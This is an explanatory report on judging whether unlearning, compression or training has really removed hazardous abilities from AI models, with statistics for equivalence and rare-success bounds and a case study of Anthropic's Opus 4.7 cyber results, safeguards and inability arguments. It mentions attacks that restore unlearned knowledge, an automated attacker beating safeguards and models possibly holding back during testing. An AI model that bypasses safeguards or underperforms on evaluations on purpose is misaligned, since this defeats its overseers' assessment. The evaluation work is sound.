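Unlearning can lower the score in one format and leave the knowledge available in another. After Feng and colleagues applied the 100-token attack, the model scored 53.9% on hazardous biology when it chose from lettered options and 26.3% when they checked its written answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since guessing works better with four options than with an open-ended question. But the attack nearly restored the original model's accuracy on multiple choice and made little difference to accuracy in written answers.

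The ranking of unlearning methods also changed with the format. In a test that searched for short prompts that would elicit the right answer, RMU and NPO both reduced success when the correct letter had to be the model's most likely next word. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU still reduced success, but NPO tended to increase it. Feng and colleagues therefore want a table of results for every format, which would stop a developer from reporting only the most flattering one. The table should also include results for different languages, because unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

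A test with a new question format can still cover the same facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that researchers should also test *derived capabilities*, skills that a model gained from the removed data and can use beyond it. In their main example, a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove the influence of that data. The model then refuses to answer any question from the data. If the data made it better at mathematics in general, it may still solve other difficult problems, and a test on the original questions would miss this.

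They recommend new tasks that don't reuse the forgotten material but depend on the skill it probably taught. For virology, a quiz might test whether a model recalls the temperature for a procedure, whereas a derived-ability test would measure whether it can diagnose a failed experiment. The model might lose the fact and keep the skill, or the reverse.

Yoon and colleagues would judge the result against a model trained from scratch without the data. If that model can solve the new problems, an unlearned model should be able to as well. This standard suits disputes about copyright or personal data, but not hazardous abilities. A model retrained without a particular set of virology papers might learn enough from other papers to remain dangerous, and an unlearned model that matched it would meet the standard without making the public safer. Yoon and colleagues accept that stopping a model from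 using information it could have learned legitimately is a different aim. They describe WMDP as a test of whether an ability has been suppressed, rather than whether the influence of particular data has been removed. Their case for testing new tasks still applies, but the safety threshold has to be based on what the model can do.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Many safety claims are that something did not change. A developer may want to show that compressing a model did not affect its refusals, or that unlearning did not reduce its knowledge of microbiology. The usual evidence is a test that showed no statistically significant difference, but a small enough test will nearly always give that result, whether or not anything changed.

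Suppose a model refuses 92 of 100 harmful requests before compression and 88 of 100 afterwards. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, treating the samples as independent, runs from a gain of 4 percentage points to a loss of 12, so the developer can't rule out that refusals fell by a tenth.

An *equivalence test* assumes that the score changed by a meaningful amount unless the data rule that out. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest change that would not matter, and then tries to reject both the claim that the score fell by at least the margin and the claim that it rose by at least the margin. With each test at the 5% level, both claims are rejected if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. In the refusal example, that interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 11, so the test does not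 establish equivalence at a margin of 5 points. When only a loss would matter, as with refusals of clearly harmful requests, the researcher can test just the first claim.

The margin should depend on how much harm a drop of that size could cause. If millions of people use a chatbot, even a 2-point fall in its refusal rate could mean many more harmful answers, so a margin chosen because earlier papers used it would be hard to defend.

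A difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. Paired tests showed significant differences in four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

Singh gives a formula for the number of paired questions needed to pass such a test 80% of the time when the true difference is zero:

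$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the share of questions that change between right and wrong, and $m$ is the margin. In published results for compressed models, $d$ was typically 14% on MMLU, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 8,656. GPQA needs only 749 at 2 points because fewer of its answers changed, but GPQA Diamond has just 198 questions, enough for a margin of about 4 points at the same rate of change. If the true difference isn't zero, all these numbers rise.

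Few people do these calculations. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a margin set in advance. In a separate collection of 1,707 comparisons, roughly 70% of the older results and 78% of the newer ones could establish neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points, because the tests were too small. The models in those comparisons may well have been equivalent.

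### An upper bound on a rare success

Hazardous tasks are often so hard that a model never succeeds in testing. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance is only 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%, close to the 5% given by the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 4.9% would succeed at least once in 14 independent attempts about half the time, so 0 out of 60 doesn't rule out success by an attacker who keeps trying. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes.

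The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Six attempts at each of ten tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 60 different tasks. If repeated attempts add no information, the result is effectively 0 out of 10, and the upper bound is 26%. In either case, the bound applies only to the prompts and tools the evaluator used, and better ones could produce a success.

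An upper bound on the model's success rate after the intervention doesn't establish a loss. Suppose the original model succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts and the altered model in none of 60. Even if the intervention had no effect, all three successes would go to the original model about 12% of the time. The developer could say that the altered model rarely succeeds, but not that the intervention caused this.

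### When nobody can test the target

Researchers can't stage a real pathogen release to test whether a model can help with one, so they test a proxy task and need transfer evidence to connect it to the target. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For instance, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examined whether relapses in the first year of multiple sclerosis treatment could stand in for disability at two years.

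The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known standard in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Writing $S$ for the surrogate, $T$ for the true outcome and $Z$ for the treatment, the second condition is roughly

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

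Once a doctor knows the patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the prediction.

For a language model, $Z$ is the intervention. Two models with the same proxy score should be equally good at the hazardous task, even if one is naturally weak and the other was deliberately weakened. Gan and colleagues' altered 4B model fails this condition if the target is difficult reasoning, because it did much better on hard questions than the 1.7B model with a similar total score. Predicting performance on hard questions from the total score would have required knowing which model had been altered.

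Prentice's standard is very demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. People can also apply it too leniently. The multiple sclerosis study counted the second condition as met if the treatment's remaining effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for relapses. A small trial could meet that condition because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect, just as a small test of refusals can miss a real change.

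Later methods estimate how strongly the surrogate and the true outcome are related at two levels. A patient-level association means that people with better surrogate values also have better outcomes, and a trial-level association means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve outcomes more. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service, that patient-level association is not sufficient.

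Correlations between different models' benchmark scores are equivalent to patient-level evidence. Kearns built a statistical model that predicts scores on unseen benchmarks better than earlier methods did. This is useful for comparing models but doesn't establish what an intervention will do to one of them. The equivalent of trial-level evidence is a set of interventions with measured changes in both the proxy and the target.

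The validation study has to resemble the case being judged. It should use the same kind of intervention, because unlearning can remove hazardous knowledge while leaving general benchmark scores largely intact, whereas quantization isn't meant to remove specific knowledge. The models should be similar in size and training, since Llama 3.2 1B may react differently from a model hundreds of times larger. The study should also cover the same range of score drops, because extrapolating to a 30-point drop is guesswork if every drop in the study was under 10 points.

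Kadadekar found that text quality was a poor guide to refusals, then built an index to identify which compressed models needed direct safety tests. The index combines four features of the wording of refusals, such as how often they begin with the same phrase. Of the 45 compressed versions studied, it flagged all ten with large hidden losses and cleared 23. However, Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same 45 versions, and says that anyone applying the index elsewhere must recalibrate it.

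Weir and Taylor also describe the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest change in a surrogate that would let a researcher predict some change in the true outcome. Predictions of DeepSWE results for Kim's compressed models were typically off by about 11 points, which suggests that a predicted loss would have to exceed roughly 20 points before a researcher could be confident of any loss.

When researchers are not allowed to test the dangerous ability itself, even the validation has to use a stand-in, such as producing a harmless virus. They must then use biological judgement to decide whether the result applies to a dangerous virus, and they should say so.

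### Cost and hazard

Some of these measurements are too expensive for most researchers. The ideal comparison for a model that has had knowledge removed is one retrained without that knowledge, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. Yoon and colleagues agree that nobody should have to retrain a leading model for every paper, and suggest that researchers state the best available substitute. If the material entered during fine-tuning, researchers can repeat only that stage without it. Otherwise, a smaller model trained with and without the material, or a saved copy of the model from before it saw the material, may be good enough. If no substitute exists, the developer can still claim that the model no longer reveals the information under stated tests.

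The extra work is a weaker excuse for skipping the rest of the design. Pairing requires no extra answers, and it cuts the number of MMLU questions needed for a 2-point margin from 7,727 to 2,164. Controls and alternative formats take little computing time when the tests are quizzes, but hundreds of attempts at long hacking tasks could take a great deal. A developer who can run only 60 attempts should report the 5% bound instead of calling the model incapable.

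Testing can also create the danger it is meant to measure. Good elicitation may produce working malware, and a successful recovery test leaves the researcher with a model that has regained its hazardous ability and a method for restoring it again. Researchers can limit this risk by working on isolated computers, deleting restored models and using harmless stand-ins. They can also share less. Singh wants researchers to publish the result for every question, while Kadadekar favours releasing scored outputs over a package of harmful requests. These aims are compatible because others can repeat the paired calculation using only a list of coded question numbers marked right or wrong.

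The hazard is a good reason to restrict who runs a test and what they publish, but not to treat an untested ability as lost. The table gives the strongest claim each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| General scores fall and nobody has tested the target | General performance fell. If the drop is large, broad and even, and the intervention was untargeted, hazardous knowledge probably fell too. |
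| A proxy falls, with transfer evidence from the same kind of intervention, similar models and the same range | The target probably fell, within a stated prediction error. |
| The target score falls in one format | The model does worse on that test. |
| The target falls in several formats and on new tasks, with equal elicitation before and after | Specific loss, under that level of elicitation. |
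| The target also falls further than matched controls, at several doses and on more than one scale | Selective loss. |
| Recovery attempts restore no more of the target than they would teach a model that never had the ability | Durable loss, against attackers with no more than the tested budget. |
| A test finds no significant difference | The change lies somewhere in the reported interval, which may include a serious loss. |
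| The 90% interval lies inside a margin declared in advance | Any change on that test is smaller than the margin. |
| No successes in $n$ independent attempts | The success rate is probably below about $3/n$ for those tasks and methods. |

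## How developers argue from reduced ability to safety

When a developer claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous, outsiders usually have only a few published scores to judge the claim by. Claude Opus 4.7 is a useful case because Anthropic presented it as weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview and had also tried to weaken its cyber abilities specifically.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the company had kept the stronger Mythos Preview from the public because of safety concerns. Anthropic wanted to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, and began with Opus 4.7.

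Anthropic described its efforts to reduce the model's cyber abilities as experiments and did not claim they had worked. Press coverage was less careful. The Decoder, for example, ran the heading "Anthropic deliberately throttles cyber capabilities".

Mowshowitz summarised the cyber results from the model's system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with each major release. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and in the Firefox test, it has to turn crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

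| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 is much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but Opus 4.6 was too. The gap is therefore not evidence that the training effort had any effect.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more informative because Opus 4.7 is the better model overall. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 80.6% on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also claims a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, a skill closely related to hacking. If cyber scores normally rise with other scores, something seems to have held them back, and the training effort is an obvious possible cause.

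The evidence for this is weak. Cybench scores had almost no room to rise above 96%. On CyberGym, the observed difference between the two models was about 1 point. With 1,507 tasks, the 95% interval for that difference is about 3 points either way, assuming the runs are independent. Changes in how Anthropic ran or scored the test may affect the score more than either model's training. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6, seven points below the figure in the table.

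Opus 4.7 also improved on one cyber test, making partial progress towards a Firefox exploit in 45.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic later put the Opus 4.7 figure at 35.2%, which would still be a large increase. The score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, fell from 83.7% to 79.3%, although Anthropic announced no attempt to make the model worse at web research. Scores can evidently stall or fall between versions without anyone intending it.

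The underlying problem is that the published change is a sum of two unknowns:

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \Delta_{\text{other training}} + \Delta_{\text{effort}}.$$

On CyberGym, the effort to reduce the model's ability and the rest of its training together changed the score by about −1 point. The effort alone lowered the score by 7 points if the rest of the training would have added 6, roughly what the next version gained, but by only 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero, if the rest would have added nothing.

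To find out whether its effort to reduce the model's cyber abilities worked, Anthropic would have to test the same model trained without that effort. Neither the announcement nor Mowshowitz's account of the cyber results mentions such a model. Outsiders can believe that Anthropic tried, but they can't tell from these results whether it succeeded.

The comparison might be practical, because Anthropic already saves and tests snapshots of its models during training. If the effort came late in training, the company could repeat only the later stages without it. Otherwise, it could train two smaller models, one with the effort and one without. Either way, Anthropic should give both versions the same cyber tests, and use ordinary software engineering, a related ability, as the control. If the version trained without the effort scored 80% on CyberGym, the released version scored 73%, and the two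 were equal at ordinary programming, that would be good evidence of a selective loss. If both scored 73% on CyberGym, the effort had no measurable effect.

### Removing an ability and restricting access to it

Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests without changing the model's weights. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor released in May, that it uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. By default, the safeguards block activities that are almost always harmful, such as developing computer worms, and risky ones with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits. They allow ordinary security work, and professionals can apply for exemptions.

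The same card includes results with the safeguards off and on. The Firefox figures are shares of 250 trials.

| Test | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on | Mythos Preview, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 1.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 70.8% |

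Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 at reproducing software flaws, but its safeguards block more, so someone who could test only the public versions would conclude that it was worse. Safeguards lowered Opus 4.7's score by 66 points, far more than the training effort could plausibly have done, yet the model lost no ability. A user with an exemption from the safeguards regains many of those points without any retraining.

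Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is open to the public with strict safeguards, while Mythos is available only to approved users. Similarly, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. These refusals help show what the public can get from Astra, but they are no evidence that it has lost any hacking skill.

Restricting access can protect the public well, but a developer who relies on it has to test it by attacking the safeguards, whereas showing that a model has lost an ability requires trying hard to elicit that ability with the safeguards off. A benchmark score with the safeguards on is a poor substitute for an attack because the benchmark doesn't adapt when it is blocked. Anthropic ran a persistent automated attacker on a series of realistic offensive tasks. The attacker completed most of them against the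 default safeguards of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. The tasks differed from CyberGym's, and some were simple, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, the 7.1% and 1.0% in the table would not lead a reader to expect the attacker to succeed at most of its tasks.

A developer might hope that bypassing a model's safeguards damages the model enough to make it less useful to an attacker. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that bypassing safeguards lowered benchmark scores less in more capable models, although it used harmless biology questions in place of harmful ones. Its researchers advised against relying on such a loss.

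The difference between removal and restriction matters most if someone steals the weights. The thief wouldn't get the company's filters, so even a restriction that worked perfectly for customers would offer no protection, while a real loss of ability would still help. Restrictions are also easier to reverse, since changing a filter can't restore an ability that was trained away. Fable 5's safeguards blocked users from searching source code for vulnerabilities, but by the time Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July, the company had decided to allow this for all users so that programmers could find bugs in their own code.

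### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the system couldn't cause a given harm even if someone wanted it to. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making this argument about cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways in which a model could cause serious harm, derives proxy tasks from them, decides how to test the model on those tasks, and uses the results to argue that the risk is acceptable.

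For example, the harm might be a novice using a model to steal data from a company. The novice has to find a flaw, exploit it, move through the network to the right machine and copy the data out. If the model fails every test of exploiting flaws, the developer argues that the attack would stop at that step.

This argument depends on several assumptions:

- The list of routes to harm is complete. A model that can't exploit software might still write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password.
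- The attacker needs the model for the step it fails at, and can't do that step alone or with another tool.
- The test is no harder than the real task, so that a model that fails the test would fail in reality too.
- The tester got as much out of the model as an attacker would, and the model wasn't holding back.
- The result will stay true after release, when users have better tools, more computing time and perhaps the ability to fine-tune.

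The Opus 5 results show how much the second assumption matters. In one test, Anthropic gave models an entry point into real open-source programs and asked them to find and exploit a flaw without further clues. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of the targets, and the stronger Mythos 5 on 80%. But Opus 5 completed the exploit on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A novice who needs the whole attack would get much less from Opus 5, while the two models are almost equally useful to an expert who can write exploits and mainly needs the flaws. Calling Opus 5 "less capable" than Mythos 5 at cyber attacks is therefore more reassuring about novices than about experts.

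The third assumption implies that unrealistically easy tests are useful for arguing that a model lacks an ability. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks that had no active defenders, and gave the model a starting point and an objective. AISI rightly lists these conditions as limitations, because success on an undefended network doesn't prove that a model could attack a defended one. But a model that fails even without defenders would probably fail with them. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, however, weakens an inability argument. AISI expects that models would do better with more tokens, so an attacker who used more might succeed where the model failed in the test.

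Opus 5 completed one simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a second network with basic security hardening, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once they had gained access. In Anthropic's own exploit tests, however, Opus 5 was clearly behind Mythos 5. Both findings may be correct, since the networks had common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, that an attacker can use without inventing a new exploit. A developer who had run only the exploit tests could have wrongly concluded that Opus 5 was also clearly behind at attacking networks.

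The third simulation, of an industrial control system, gives another reason not to rank models by general strength. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, but no other model has, including the later Mythos 5.

A low score that isn't zero is also a weak basis for an inability argument, which has to show that the model cannot do the task, not just that it rarely succeeds. Opus 4.7 wrote full Firefox exploits in 3 of 250 trials, or 1.2%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because the trials started from 50 kinds of crash and the three successes may have come from only one or two of them.

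Developers sometimes add that they never trained a model to be dangerous. This is little reassurance when the model is improving in general. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks and thinks that its skill in them probably comes from general improvement. In a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, while Opus 4.8 produced 2 in the same number of trials. Efforts to limit cyber ability may therefore have to be stronger with each new model.

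### Arguing from a stronger model

Developers can skip much of the testing of a new model if they have already judged a stronger one to be safe enough. Anthropic has a threshold for a model's ability to help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, does not reach this threshold because several models with greater ability in this area don't reach it. Anthropic used only automated tests on Haiku and skipped the more expensive studies with human experts and participants.

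The logic is sound if the weaker model is no better at anything that matters for the harm. Let $A_i$ be the weaker model's level on ability $i$ and $B_i$ the stronger model's. The argument needs

$$A_i \le B_i \quad \text{for every relevant } i,$$

but a general score supports only the claim that a weighted average of the $A_i$ is lower than the same average of the $B_i$. A model can have a lower average and still be ahead on the one ability that was holding the stronger model back.

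Haiku 5.5 is a mild example. Its average is lower than those of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it did better than both on part of a test of predicting RNA sequence properties. Anthropic reports this result and adds that Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to carry out long research tasks. This response seems adequate because it addresses the specific ability rather than relying on Haiku's lower average.

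Two models with similar general scores can also differ greatly in a specific ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. But Anthropic estimates that Sonnet is "well below" Opus at developing new weapons, and for that reason released it with narrower biology safeguards, a choice it could not have justified with the index alone.

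The argument also depends on a correct assessment of the stronger model. Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 stays below the threshold relies heavily on expert testers, who found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors. If the testers missed something, the conclusions about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may be wrong too.

The comparison with Mythos Preview is much better evidence of Opus 4.7's safety for biology than for cyber attacks. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below its threshold for new biological weapons, and also gave direct evidence about Opus 4.7, such as the model's difficulty in telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. But Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's cyber abilities too risky for wide release, so a weaker model could still be unsafe. Opus 4.6 was the more relevant comparison for cyber because it was already public. If Opus 4.7 was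 about equally good at cyber attacks, releasing it added little cyber risk, whether or not the effort to reduce that ability in training worked.

A model's risk also depends on who can use it. Anthropic acknowledges that the general release of Opus 4.7 opened routes to harm that didn't exist for Mythos Preview, which only a small group of partners could use. A weaker model with millions of users could cause more harm than a stronger one with a few dozen.

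### What critics want developers to publish

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has followed AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. A company may report high scores on biology or hacking tests and conclude that its model isn't dangerous, without saying what score would have led it to conclude otherwise. He also wrote that companies don't get the best performance out of their models in testing and don't publish enough for outsiders to tell how much this matters.

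Anthropic has partly answered the first complaint in one area. To judge whether a model could replace its research staff, it uses a test built from engineering problems that the staff have solved. It thinks a model able to replace them would score 85%, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Outsiders can dispute that threshold, but at least Anthropic has stated one. The cyber results for Opus 4.7 had no such threshold. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic still hadn't added cyber attacks to the risks covered by its main safety policy, so readers couldn't tell what cyber score would have changed the decision to release the model.

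A developer can also base its case for safety on safeguards instead of inability. Anthropic says it can't rule out with full confidence that its models could significantly help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treats them as if they could and adds safeguards. It argues that these safeguards make it less important to decide exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold, and so it may discuss that question in less detail. This is reasonable, and more honest than claiming inability on the basis of an ambiguous test result. But the case for safety then depends on the safeguards and the security of the model weights, so the developer should give the public equally detailed evidence about both.

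In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues make a more specific request. They want companies to report results from both before and after adding safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. Readers need the earlier results to know what a thief or a successful attacker would obtain, and the later ones to know what ordinary users can do. The side-by-side cyber results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 meet this request, and they make it obvious that the public models' low scores come from blocking.

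Training meant to weaken a model also needs a before-and-after comparison. Opus 4.7's results with safeguards off already include any effect of that training, so they can't serve as the "before" figure. Anthropic could publish the cyber and programming scores of a version trained without it and still keep the training method secret.
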